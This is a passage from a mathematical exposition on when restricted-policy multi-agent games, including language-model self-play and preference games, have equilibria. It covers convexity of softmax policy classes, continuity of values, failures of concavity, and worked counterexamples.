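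The averaged KL limit can give a policy set that is convex but not statewise convex. Take two states with equal weights, two actions in each, and a reference that plays both actions equally often. A policy that is deterministic in state one and follows the reference in state two has an average divergence of $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about 0.347. So does a policy that follows the reference in state one and is deterministic in state two. A limit of 0.35 allows both policies and their equal-weight average, whose divergence is about 0.13. But it excludes the policy that combines their deterministic parts, which has a divergence of about 0.693.

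The weights must be fixed. If they are instead the frequencies with which the learner visits each state, they depend on every player's policy, and the limit becomes a shared constraint. Limits on expected cost are also shared constraints.

A softmax policy gives each action a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. With one unbounded score per state and action, a learner can approach a deterministic policy but never reach it, so the learner may have no best response. If every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, the class consists of exactly the policies in which no action is more than $e^{2B}$ times as likely as another in the same state. These conditions are linear inequalities in the action probabilities, so the class is compact and statewise convex.

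### A softmax class that is not convex

The scores usually depend on a smaller number of parameters. Let a player have actions 0, 1 and 2 in a single state, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta a}$ for a single parameter $\theta$. At $\theta=0$ the probabilities are (1, 1, 1)/3, and at $\theta=\ln 2$ they are (1, 2, 4)/7. The midpoint between these two policies is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac17,\tfrac27,\tfrac47\right)=\tfrac1{42}(10,13,19).$$

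For every policy in the class, the square of the middle probability equals the product of the other two, because $(e^{\theta})^2=1\cdot e^{2\theta}$. The probabilities at the midpoint are in the ratio $10:13:19$. Since $13^2=169$ and $10\cdot 19=190$, the midpoint is not in the class.

Because of this gap, the following zero-sum game has no equilibrium. Player 1's policies come from this class, with $\theta$ between $-\ln 2$ and $\ln 2$, and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 receives 1 from player 2 if it plays action 0 against left or action 2 against right, and otherwise both players receive 0. If player 2 plays left with probability $y$, player 1's expected payoff is $y\,p_0+(1-y)\,p_2$, where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$.

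If $\theta>0$, action 2 is more likely than action 0, so player 2's best response is to play left. Player 1 then does best by making action 0 as likely as possible, which means moving to $\theta=-\ln 2$. The case $\theta<0$ is symmetric. At $\theta=0$ player 2 is indifferent. If $y\neq 1/2$, player 1 gains by shifting slightly towards the side that player 2 plays more often. If $y=1/2$, player 1's payoff is $(1-p_1)/2$, which is 1/3 at $\theta=0$ and 5/14 at either end of the interval, so player 1 again gains by moving away from $\theta=0$. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

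When $\theta$ itself is the strategy, player 1's strategy set is a closed interval and its payoff is continuous, but the payoff is not concave. It is not even quasi-concave, because when $y=1/2$ it is lower at $\theta=0$ than at points on either side.

With mixtures, the game does have an equilibrium. Player 1 chooses each end of the interval with probability 1/2, which makes its overall action probabilities (5, 4, 5)/14, and player 2 plays left with probability 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is then 5/14. No single $\theta$ gives these action probabilities, because $4^2 \neq 5\cdot5$.

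There is a general convexity test for softmax policies whose scores are linear in the parameters, which statisticians call an exponential family. By a result in *Optimally approximating exponential families* (2011), an exponential family that contains the uniform distribution is convex only if it is a partition family, in which the actions are divided into groups and those in the same group always have equal probabilities. *Maximal Information Divergence from Statistical Models defined by Neural Networks* (2013) contains the same characterisation.

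The test uses the feature vector of each action, which contains the numbers that multiply the parameters in the action's score. The family is a partition family exactly when the distinct feature vectors are the corners of a simplex. With one parameter, a simplex is a line segment with two corners. Three actions with features 0, 1 and 2 fail the test because 1 lies between the other two. Three actions with features 0, 1 and 1 pass, and the second and third actions always have equal probabilities.

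With several states, a convex policy class must have a convex set of action probabilities in each state, but this is not sufficient. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the odds of the first action are $e^{\theta}$ in state one and $e^{2\theta}$ in state two. In each state, the possible probabilities of the first action form an interval, which is convex. But the odds in state two are always the square of the odds in state one, so the class is a curve inside the square of all policies. It contains the probability pairs (1/2, 1/2) at $\theta=0$ and (2/3, 4/5) at $\theta=\ln2$, but not their midpoint, which has odds of 7/5 and 13/7, because 13/7 is not the square of 7/5. If the odds were $e^{\theta}$ in both states, the two probabilities would always be equal, and the class would be the diagonal of the square, which is convex.

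This test does not cover networks with hidden layers. In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) found that the set of functions that networks of a fixed size can compute is highly non-convex, except possibly for a few exotic activation functions. They also found that, for every activation function in practical use, this set is not closed in $L^p$ norms, which add up the error over all inputs.

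A sequence of network functions can converge to a function outside the set only if the weights grow without bound. If the weights stay bounded, some subsequence of them converges, and the network with the limiting weights computes the limiting function. Bounding the weights therefore closes the set, but in general does not make it convex. These theorems concern functions on a continuum of inputs. In a game with few states, a large enough network can produce any table of positive probabilities, so its policy class is the same as that of a softmax with one unbounded parameter per state and action.

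### Concave action probabilities are affine

One might hope to escape the problem by assuming that each action probability is concave in the parameters. This assumption is much stronger than it looks. Probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\pi_\theta(a|s)=1-\sum_{b\ne a}\pi_\theta(b|s).$$

If every probability is concave in $\theta$, the sum on the right is concave, so 1 minus the sum is convex. So $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is both concave and convex, which makes it affine (linear plus a constant).

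The argument also works for a continuum of actions, where a policy is a density. Concavity makes the density at the midpoint of two parameter vectors at least as large, for every action, as the average of the densities at those two vectors. Both the midpoint density and the average integrate to 1, so they must be equal for almost every action. The same holds for any other weighted average.

An affine function maps a convex compact set of parameters to a convex compact set of policies. The assumption therefore allows only policy classes that are convex in their action probabilities, and excludes softmax and neural-network policies except in special cases.

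Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, assume compact convex parameter sets and action probabilities that are concave in the parameters, and use this to prove that an equilibrium exists. They name three kinds of policy that qualify. Each learner in their setting observes the state and its own reward, but not the other players' actions or rewards.

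Two of the parameterisations pass the affine test. In direct parameterisation, the parameters are the action probabilities. In the $\alpha$-greedy version, each action probability is $(1-\alpha)$ times its parameter plus a constant.

The third kind is the Gaussian policy, whose action is normally distributed around a mean that is linear in the parameters. Chen and Li require a bounded action set in which every action lies within one standard deviation of every possible mean. A normal density is concave within one standard deviation of its mean, but only about 68% of its probability lies there. The density over the allowed actions therefore integrates to at most about 0.68, while their definition of a policy requires it to integrate to 1.

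Normalizing the policy gives a true density, but that density is not affine in the parameters, so it cannot be concave in them for every action. Clipping out-of-range actions to the boundary also fails, because it makes the probability of the upper boundary convex, not concave, in the mean.

Affine probabilities do not guarantee an equilibrium either. Tied policies are affine in their parameters, yet Bowling and Veloso found a game in which players with tied policies have no equilibrium. Chen and Li bound the gain from a deviation by weighting each state by how often the current policy visits it, although the new policy may visit it more or less often. This step is valid if a single policy in the class does at least as well as both policies in every state. A statewise convex class always contains such a policy, but a tied class may not. Their proof therefore covers direct and $\alpha$-greedy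 policies, but not every class that meets their assumptions.

### What compact parameters prove

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, prove that an equilibrium exists in a game between two neural networks without assuming convexity. Both start as copies of one pretrained model that handles images and text. Given an image, the Challenger writes a true claim about it and a slightly altered false one, and the Solver judges each claim. The game is zero-sum. The Solver earns a reward for its judgements, and the Challenger gains when that reward falls and when the two claims are similar.

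Their proposition assumes that both parameter sets are compact, that the payoff is continuous in the parameters, and that the images come from a finite or compact set. Glicksberg's theorem then implies that the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which here are probability distributions over parameter vectors.

Compactness is a mild assumption. Qiu and colleagues remark that weight decay and gradient clipping "implicitly enforce compactness". For plain gradient steps, the two together do keep the weights bounded, because decay shrinks the weights at each step and clipping limits the size of the gradient. With decay rate $\lambda$ and a gradient norm of at most $c$, weights whose norm starts below $c/\lambda$ stay below it, provided that decay removes less than the whole of the weights at each step. The strategy set can then be all weight vectors with norm at most $c/\lambda$.

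The proof also treats log-likelihoods as bounded because the vocabulary is finite, but a word's probability can still be arbitrarily close to 0. A compact parameter set together with a softmax output does bound them.

The proof does not justify its step from mixed strategies to single networks. It equates the payoff that the Solver can guarantee with one parameter vector and the payoff to which the Challenger can hold it with one parameter vector. Glicksberg's theorem gives this equality only for distributions over parameter vectors. In the softmax game above, when each player must use a single parameter vector, player 1 can guarantee only 1/3, while player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 5/14. The next proposition in *DUEL* treats an equilibrium as one pair of networks and concludes, among other things, that the Solver is equally accurate on true and false claims, but the existence result does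 not show that there is such a pair.

The method trains one Challenger and one Solver, so if every equilibrium requires a random draw from several networks, training has no equilibrium pair to converge to. Averaging the weights of those networks is not equivalent to drawing one of them at random. In the softmax game, averaging $-\ln2$ and $\ln2$ gives $\theta=0$, which is player 1's worst reply to an even mix of left and right.

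Qiu and colleagues report that the Solver's accuracy during self-play levelled off at about 65% after 2,000 steps. For a seven-billion-parameter model, its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 64.6 to 66.0. These results are evidence that the training is useful, but either network could still gain by switching to quite different weights, even when accuracy is steady. Petersen and colleagues found that two networks can compute nearly the same function even when no weights near the first network's produce the second network's function. A search limited to small weight changes can therefore miss even policies that are close to the current one.

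### Continuity of the discounted value

For discounted rewards in a game with finitely many states and actions, each player's value is always continuous in the joint policy.

Fix a joint policy $\pi$. A player's expected reward in a state and the probability of moving from one state to another are both sums of products of action probabilities, so they are continuous in $\pi$. Now count only the rewards from the first $T$ steps. This truncated value is a finite combination of the same quantities, so it is continuous too. If no reward is larger than $R$ in absolute value, the rewards left out add up to at most

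$$\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^tR=\frac{\gamma^T R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards after the first 44 steps contribute less than 1% of the largest possible value. The bound on the contribution after $T$ steps is the same for every policy and shrinks to 0 as $T$ grows. The full value is therefore a uniform limit of continuous functions, so it is continuous.

If each of $n$ players moves at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability between actions in any state, no player's value changes by more than $2n\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)^2$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound loosens quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

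If the parameters are the strategies, the map from parameters to probabilities must also be continuous. A softmax output satisfies this, but a network that always plays its highest-scoring action does not, because the action switches abruptly when two scores cross.

### Where average reward jumps

Some learners maximise average reward, the long-run mean reward per step. This payoff can be discontinuous in the policy. Suppose a player receives 1 per step in its starting state, and at each step moves with probability $\delta$ to a second state, where the reward is 0 forever. If $\delta=0$, the average reward is 1. If $\delta$ is positive, however small, the player stays in the first state for $1/\delta$ steps on average and receives nothing from then on, so the average reward is 0.

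The discounted value has no such jump. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the same scale, it equals

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

At $\delta=0.01$ this is 0.92 for $\gamma=0.9$, 0.50 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.09 for $\gamma=0.999$. The slope at $\delta=0$ gets steeper as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and in the limit there is a jump at $\delta=0$.

If the payoff is discontinuous, even a single player may have no best response. Suppose a player starts in the first of two states and can choose "go" or "stay" in each. In the first state the reward is always 0, "stay" keeps the player there, and "go" moves it permanently to the second. In the second state "stay" gives a reward of 1 and "go" gives 0. A player with tied policies must choose "go" with the same probability $x$ in both states. Its average reward is $1-x$ for any positive $x$, but 0 at $x=0$, because it then never leaves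 the first state. The average reward can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, even though the policy set is the closed interval from 0 to 1.

The usual fix is to assume that the game is ergodic. Bowling and Veloso require that under every joint policy, each state can be reached from every other with positive probability in finite time. The long-run share of time spent in each state then does not depend on the start state. These shares are the only solution of a system of linear equations whose coefficients vary continuously with the policy, so the shares vary continuously too. The average reward is the sum over states of each state's share times its expected reward, so it is also continuous.

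In the first example, suppose the player returns from the second state with a fixed probability $\beta$ per step. Its share of time in the rewarding state is then $\beta/(\beta+\delta)$. For $\beta=0.01$, this falls smoothly from 1 at $\delta=0$ to 1/2 at $\delta=0.01$. The game is not ergodic at $\delta=0$, since the player never goes back to the second state after leaving it, but the payoff is still continuous there because the player ends up in the rewarding state wherever it starts. A single set of recurrent states (states that play keeps returning to) is therefore enough for continuity. The jump reappears if the player can also choose $\beta=0$, because at $\delta=\beta=0$ it never leaves the state it starts in.

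Minimum exploration can ensure this condition. If all players give every action at least some fixed positive probability, the same moves between states are possible under all their policies. It is then enough to check once that uniformly random play can get from every state to every other.

Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, study a harder case, in which each player maximises its average reward under the worst transition probabilities in an uncertainty set. They construct a zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. A small change in policy can let the worst-case transitions trap a player in a different group of states.

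To exclude this, Roch and Wang first assume that the uncertainty set is compact and convex, and that under every transition rule in the set, every deterministic joint policy gives an irreducible chain, meaning that each state can be reached from every other. Random policies then need no separate check, because each allows all the moves of some deterministic policy. Roch and Wang prove that an equilibrium exists under this assumption. For learners that must explore, the assumption is stronger than continuity requires, because it covers deterministic policies that these learners can never play.

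They also treat weakly communicating games, in which play may settle into different groups of states but the best achievable average reward is still well defined. For these games they use an equation for the optimal value to construct a smaller set of policies, instead of using the full set of best responses. They show that every policy in this smaller set is a best response, and that the resulting map has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium.

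### KL terms that become infinite

A penalty for straying from a reference policy can also break continuity. If the player's action probabilities in a state are $p$ and the reference probabilities are $q$, the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is

$$KL(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where a term with $p(a)=0$ counts as 0. If the reference gives every action a positive probability, this is continuous on the whole simplex, edges included, and never exceeds $\ln(1/q_{\min})$, where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest reference probability. Its slope becomes infinite at the edge, but the existence theorem does not use slopes.

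An entropy bonus, which rewards random play, is a penalty of this kind, because entropy equals $\ln|\mathcal A|$ minus the divergence from the uniform distribution, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds such a bonus to the payoffs of language-model agents that work together, with a weight that can differ between agents and states. The bonus stays between 0 and $\ln|\mathcal A|$, so it causes no problem for continuity. *DICE* also uses a KL term in its learning rule, which affects how the agents move towards an equilibrium but is not part of the payoffs that the theorem concerns.

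If the reference assigns probability 0 to an action, the penalty is infinite for every policy that uses that action. The simplest fix is to remove the action from the player's action set. The remaining policies form a closed convex set on which the penalty is finite and continuous.

Removal may be impossible when the penalty compares visit frequencies, as in the example from Barakat and colleagues, where the target can be an expert's record. A finite record usually omits some state-action pairs. If chance or the other players' moves take the learner to such a pair whatever it does, every policy has an infinite penalty. Mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the target avoids this. With 100 pairs and a uniform share of 1%, every pair has a target frequency of at least 0.0001, and the penalty cannot exceed $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2.

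The reverse divergence, $KL(q\,\|\,p)$, is infinite when the player gives probability 0 to an action that the reference uses. The payoff is then minus infinity at those points on the edge of the simplex, so the theorem does not apply directly.

Here one can remove the edge of the policy set without losing any equilibrium. In a one-state game, let $W$ be the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible rewards, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of the penalty. Copying the reference incurs no penalty, so a policy with a divergence above $W/\lambda$ is always worse than copying and is never a best response. The remaining policies, those with $KL(q\,\|\,p)\le W/\lambda$, form a closed convex set on which the payoff is continuous. An equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original, because any deviation outside the set is worse than copying the reference, which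 is in the set.

For two actions, a uniform reference and $W=\lambda=1$, the remaining probabilities run from about 0.035 to 0.965. The same argument works state by state in a discounted game, with $W/(\lambda(1-\gamma))$ as the limit, if the player incurs the penalty in each state it visits and can choose its probabilities in each state independently.

A strict limit on the divergence in either direction causes none of these difficulties, because the set excludes policies with infinite divergence.

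## Checking that each player's payoff is concave in its own policy

Besides compact, convex policy sets and continuous values, Rosen's theorem requires each player's value to be concave in its own policy for any fixed policies of the other players. This always holds in a game with one state but often fails when there are several. When it fails, the game may have no equilibrium even if every policy set is convex.

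### Games with one state

In a one-state game, the players face the same matrix of rewards at every step. If $R_i(a)$ is player $i$'s reward when the players choose the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, its discounted value is

$$V_i^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{a}R_i(a)\prod_{j=1}^{n}\pi_j(a_j).$$

Each term multiplies one probability from each player, so no term contains two of player $i$'s own probabilities. If the others keep their policies fixed, the value is linear in player $i$'s policy because it is a weighted sum of that player's probabilities. The weight on each action is the discounted reward the player would expect from always choosing it.

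Bowling and Veloso use this to prove that a one-state game has a restricted equilibrium whenever every player's restricted policy space is convex. The proof checks Rosen's conditions one by one:

1. Each restricted policy space is non-empty and compact by definition, and convex by assumption.
2. The value is a polynomial in the action probabilities, so it is continuous in the joint policy.
3. The value is linear in each player's own policy, so it is concave in that policy.

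The game therefore has a restricted equilibrium by Rosen's theorem. The proof also works for average reward, because in a one-state game the average reward is the same sum without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The payoff stays concave if the designer adds a KL penalty for straying from a reference policy $q$. Both $KL(p\,\|\,q)$ and $KL(q\,\|\,p)$ are convex in the player's policy $p$, and subtracting a convex function from a linear one leaves a concave function. An entropy bonus also keeps the payoff concave, because entropy is concave. Either term makes the payoff nonlinear, so Nash's theorem for finite games does not cover it, but Rosen's does.

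### Two restricted games worked out

One can now derive the equilibrium of the earlier rock-paper-scissors game in which the column player must play paper half the time. The column player's policy space is the line segment between $s_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and $s_2=(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where the entries are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. If the column player puts weight $w$ on $s_1$, it plays rock with probability $w/2$ and scissors with probability $(1-w)/2$. The row player's expected reward is then

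- $-w/2$ from rock,
- $w-\tfrac12$ from paper,
- $(1-w)/2$ from scissors.

Scissors always earns 1/2 more than rock, so the row player never plays rock. Paper and scissors earn the same when $w=2/3$. If $w$ were larger, the row player would play only paper, and the column player would do better by moving to $s_2$. If $w$ were smaller, the row player would play only scissors, and the column player would do better by moving to $s_1$. So $w=2/3$ in equilibrium, and the column player's policy is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

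The row player's probabilities must also make the column player indifferent between $s_1$ and $s_2$. If the row player plays paper with probability $r$ and scissors otherwise, the column player loses $r/2$ on average with $s_1$ and $\tfrac12-r$ with $s_2$. These are equal at $r=1/3$, so the row player plays (0, 1/3, 2/3) and earns 1/6 per round.

Bowling and Veloso's other restricted game is Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their regiments between two battlefields. Whoever sends more regiments to a battlefield earns 1 plus the number of enemy regiments defeated there, and the opponent loses the same amount. With four regiments against three, the stronger player earns 14/9 on average in equilibrium.

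Now suppose the stronger player controls only two of its regiments, and each of the other two lands on either battlefield with probability 1/2. The two controlled regiments can be placed in three ways, and each placement gives a fixed probability distribution over the five possible divisions of the army. The policy space is therefore the convex hull of three distributions, and an equilibrium exists. In it, the stronger player sends both controlled regiments to one battlefield, chosen by a coin toss. The weaker player sends all three of its regiments to one battlefield, also chosen by a coin toss. The stronger player's average payoff falls from 14/9 to 0.

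### Whole responses as single actions

One can fit a language model into a one-state game by treating each complete response as one action. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, let two policies answer the same prompt. A preference model estimates the probability $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. The expected score of policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$ is

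$$\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,\mathcal P(y\succ y').$$

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) collects the preference probabilities in a matrix with a row and a column for each response. If there are finitely many responses, for example because their length is limited, this is an ordinary but very large matrix game. The score is linear in each player's response distribution, and it stays linear when the prompts vary because neither player's response affects which prompt comes next.

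Each player's payoff is therefore concave in its own policy on any compact convex set of response distributions. The distributions that a network of fixed size can produce usually do not form a convex set, so treating each response as a single action shows that the payoff is concave but not that the policy set is convex.

### Two choices in a row

The simplest failure of concavity needs only one learner. It chooses A or B in a start state, which takes it to a state that records this choice. There it chooses A or B again, and it earns 1 if it repeats its first choice and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that it first chooses A, $q_1$ the probability that it chooses A after A, and $q_2$ the probability that it chooses A after B. Leaving out the discount factor, which only rescales the payoff, its value is

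$$V=p\,q_1+(1-p)(1-q_2).$$

The policies "always A" ($p=q_1=q_2=1$) and "always B" ($p=q_1=q_2=0$) each earn 1. Their midpoint, $p=q_1=q_2=\tfrac12$, earns only $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. The value is not concave, because concavity would require the midpoint to earn at least 1.

The value is not even quasi-concave, because the midpoint of "always A" and "always B" earns less than either policy. The theorem of Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan therefore does not apply either. Both policies are best responses but their midpoint is not, so the set of best responses is not convex and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

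The learner's value contains a product of two of its own probabilities, which cannot happen in a one-state game. If the learner tosses one coin at the start to choose between "always A" and "always B", it earns 1 every time. Averaging the two policies state by state makes it toss a new coin in each state, and the two tosses disagree half the time.

Suppose the two choices are the two words of a response. The learner earns 1 for the responses AA and BB and 0 for AB and BA. Averaging the response distributions of "always A" and "always B" gives AA and BB half the time each, which earns 1. A learner that picks its words one at a time can also produce this distribution, with $p=\tfrac12$, $q_1=1$ and $q_2=0$. The payoff is linear in the probabilities of whole responses but not concave in the probabilities of the next word.

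In a multi-turn conversation, the user responds between the model's replies, so we cannot treat all the model's replies as a single action. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that an equilibrium exists in this setting using a property weaker than concavity. The next section explains this property.

### How common the failure is

This problem also arises with a single learner. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives a Markov decision process with deterministic transitions whose value is not concave in either the action probabilities or the scores of a softmax policy.

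A learner's payoff can fail to be concave even when it has only a few numbers to choose. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a learner that chooses only the weights with which it draws one of a few fixed controllers at each step. The paper constructs a process with five states, two actions and two controllers in which the value is not concave in the weights. The repeat-your-choice example shows why. If the controllers are "always A" and "always B", and the learner draws "always A" with probability $w$ at each step, its value is $w^2+(1-w)^2$, which is 1 at $w=0$ and $w=1$ but only 1/2 at $w=1/2$.

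A learner's value can also fail to be concave when it has a choice in only one state, if it can return to that state. Suppose the player from the last section, who leaves a rewarding state for good with probability $\delta$ per step, can choose $\delta$. Its value, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is 1 at $\delta=0$, about 0.18 at $\delta=0.5$ and 0.1 at $\delta=1$. If it were concave, it would be at least 0.55 at $\delta=0.5$.

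This value is still quasi-concave, because it falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The same is true whenever a player can vary its probabilities in only one state. Let $x$ be the list of its probabilities there. Let $b$ list, for each action, the expected discount factor at the player's next return to the state (counted as 0 if it never returns), and let $c$ list the discounted rewards it expects before that return. The value from that state is then

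$$\frac{c\cdot x}{1-b\cdot x}.$$

The denominator $1-b\cdot x$ is positive because no entry of $b$ exceeds $\gamma$. The value is therefore at least $t$ exactly when $c\cdot x\ge t(1-b\cdot x)$, which is a linear inequality in $x$. For every $t$, the policies with value at least $t$ form a convex set, so the value is quasi-concave. The value from the start state is a constant plus a non-negative multiple of this one, so it is quasi-concave too. Quasi-concavity can therefore fail only for a player that chooses in at least two states. If every player chooses from a convex set in only one state and no shared constraint links the players, an equilibrium exists even though Rosen's condition may fail.

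Fink's theorem guarantees an equilibrium whenever the players can use all their policies, even if the values are far from concave. In the repeat-your-choice example, the policies that are best from every state, not only from the start, have $q_1=1$, $q_2=0$ and any $p$. These form a convex set, and one can apply Kakutani's theorem to sets of this kind. This argument relies on payoffs being sums of rewards. Barakat and colleagues note that it does not carry over to players whose payoffs are other concave functions of their visit frequencies, because the best-response sets are then not convex.

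### Testing a learning problem for the failure

A single midpoint can show that Rosen's theorem does not apply under a given description of the strategies. The test holds the other players' policies fixed and compares two of one player's policies with their state-by-state average. If the average earns less than the mean of the two policies' payoffs, the payoff is not concave. If it earns less than the worse of the two, the payoff is not quasi-concave either. One can estimate all three payoffs by running the policies in a simulator, but the comparison is reliable only if the differences are larger than the sampling error.

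Good pairs to test are policies that earn about the same payoff through different coordinated plans, such as two robots passing each other on the left or on the right. Random pairs may not reveal a failure of concavity. No number of successful tests proves concavity, because the condition covers every pair of policies against every joint policy of the other players. A proof has to come from the structure of the game, as it does for games with one state.

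### A game with convex policy sets and no equilibrium

Bowling and Veloso give an example, which they credit to Martin Zinkevich, of a game with several states that has no equilibrium even though every player's policy set is convex. The version below is simpler.

In a start state, the column player chooses L to move the game to a left state or R to move it to a right state. There, the column player chooses L or R again while the row player chooses U or D. The row player loses 1 to the column player if they play D and L in the left state or U and R in the right state. Otherwise both receive 0.

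Both players have tied policies. The row player plays U with the same probability $p$ in both of its states, and the column player plays L with the same probability $q$ in all three of its states. Each policy set is the interval $[0, 1]$, so it is compact and convex.

The game reaches the left state with probability $q$, and the row player then pays 1 with probability $(1-p)q$. It reaches the right state with probability $1-q$, and the row player then pays 1 with probability $p(1-q)$. The row player's expected payoff is therefore

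$$V_{\text{row}}=-\left[(1-p)\,q^2+p\,(1-q)^2\right],$$

and the column player's is the same expression without the minus sign. The row player's payoff is linear in $p$ and causes no trouble. The column player's payoff has second derivative $2(1-p)+2p=2$ in $q$, so it is strictly convex, and any point strictly between two values of $q$ is worse than the better of the two. All the column player's best responses are therefore at the ends, $q=0$ or $q=1$. At $q=1$ it earns $1-p$, and at $q=0$ it earns $p$. This leaves three cases:

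- If $p<\tfrac12$, its only best response is $q=1$. The row player's best response to $q=1$ is $p=1$, which contradicts $p<\tfrac12$.
- If $p>\tfrac12$, its only best response is $q=0$. The row player's best response to $q=0$ is $p=0$, which contradicts $p>\tfrac12$.
- If $p=\tfrac12$, both $q=0$ and $q=1$ are best responses. Against either of them, the row player gains by moving to $p=0$ or $p=1$, so $p=\tfrac12$ is not a best response.

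No joint policy is an equilibrium. The existence proof fails in the third case because the column player's best responses are 0 and 1 but nothing in between.

If the players use only deterministic policies, the game is equivalent to matching pennies. The row player loses nothing at (U, L) or (D, R) and loses 1 at (U, R) or (D, L). In matching pennies, the players reach an equilibrium by randomising evenly. Here, randomising evenly lowers the column player's payoff because it randomises twice, and half the time its action earns it nothing in the state it has reached.

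### No approximate equilibrium

This game has no exact equilibrium, and the learners cannot settle at an approximate one either. Whatever $p$ is, the column player can earn $\max(p,1-p)$, which is at least 1/2. Whatever $q$ is, the row player can hold its loss to $\min(q^2,(1-q)^2)$, which is at most 1/4. At any joint policy, the two players' possible gains from switching therefore add up to at least 1/4, so at least one player could gain 1/8 or more.

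The difference between 1/2 and 1/4 is the duality gap, which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *Imperfect-Recall Games* to test whether two-player zero-sum games have equilibria. The gap is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1, minus the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee itself. If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, there is a joint strategy from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Conversely, if such a joint strategy exists, the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$, so an exact equilibrium exists only if the gap is 0. The test works for any family of strategies, including restricted policies.

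Each player still has a policy that maximizes its worst-case payoff, namely $p=\tfrac12$ for the row player and $q=\tfrac12$ for the column player. Bowling and Veloso point out that policies of this kind, which algorithms such as Minimax-Q look for in zero-sum games, still exist here. The two policies do not form an equilibrium, because when both players use them, the column player earns 1/4 but could earn 1/2 by always choosing L.

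### The published version of the game

Bowling and Veloso's game differs from the one above in its timing and rewards. After each visit to the left or right state, play returns to the start. The column player's first choice leads to the intended state with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and to the opposite state with a small probability $\varepsilon$. This noise ensures that play keeps visiting every state, so the example also covers average reward. Their earlier version, a 2002 technical report, has no noise, and its players repeat the matrix game of the left or right state forever with a discount factor of 0.5.

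In both versions, the published rewards are gains for the row player. It receives 1 for U and L in the left state and 1 for D and R in the right state. Without noise, and up to a constant factor, the column player's payoff is then

$$-\left[p\,q^2+(1-p)(1-q)^2\right].$$

This payoff is concave in $q$, so Rosen's theorem applies, and the published game does have an equilibrium, at $p=q=\tfrac12$. According to the paper's proof, the column player's only best responses to an even mix of U and D are deterministic L and deterministic R. But with the published rewards, the column player loses 1/2 on average by playing either of these and only 1/4 by mixing evenly. Noise with $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$ does not change this.

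Turning the row player's gains into losses repairs the example by reversing the curvature. The simplified game does this and also swaps the names U and D, so that the column player's best responses match those in the proof. The repair also works with the published timing and noise, because the column player's payoff is convex in $q$ for every $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$. Bowling and Veloso are therefore still right that convex policy sets do not guarantee a restricted equilibrium in a game with several states.

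The next section shows which changes to the players' policy sets bring an equilibrium back.

### Forgetful players

Tied policies also arise when a player forgets what it has done. Tewolde and colleagues study these games, called games of imperfect recall, and note that designers sometimes make programs forget on purpose. For example, the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em poker dropped unimportant information about the past to represent the present in more detail.

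One of their examples is a penalty shoot-out, a variation on a game by Wichardt. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten its first choice. The shot goes left or right only if the two choices agree, in which case the shooter plays matching pennies against the goalkeeper. In an equilibrium, neither player could favour one side. But if the shooter randomises evenly at both moments, its two choices often differ, and it could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by choosing the same side both times, so the game has no equilibrium.

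The shooter's problem is the repeat-your-choice example with an opponent added. The states after A and after B look alike to the shooter, so $q_1=q_2$, but its first choice is unrestricted. A game can therefore lose its equilibrium even when the only restriction is that a player must use the same probabilities in two states it can't tell apart.

There is also no general limit on how far the payoffs of forgetful players can depart from concavity. Tewolde and colleagues show how to construct a game of imperfect recall whose expected payoffs are any given set of polynomials. They also prove that distinguishing such games that have an exact equilibrium from those that lack even an approximate one is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even for two-player zero-sum games. Computer scientists believe that $\Sigma_2^P$ is a harder class of problems than NP. A fast test that settles every case is therefore unlikely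 to exist, so in practice one looks for structure in the game or the policy sets that guarantees an equilibrium.

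## Proving existence when concavity fails

Rosen's proof uses concavity only to make the sets of best proposals convex. In many games with several states, the best responses, or a suitable subset of them, form a convex set even though the payoffs are not concave, and Kakutani's theorem still gives an equilibrium. Describing a policy by how often it visits each state can also help, as can looking for joint policies at which no player's gradient points to an improvement. If none of these arguments works, a designer can change the game by letting players randomize over whole policies or by adding an entropy or KL term to their payoffs.

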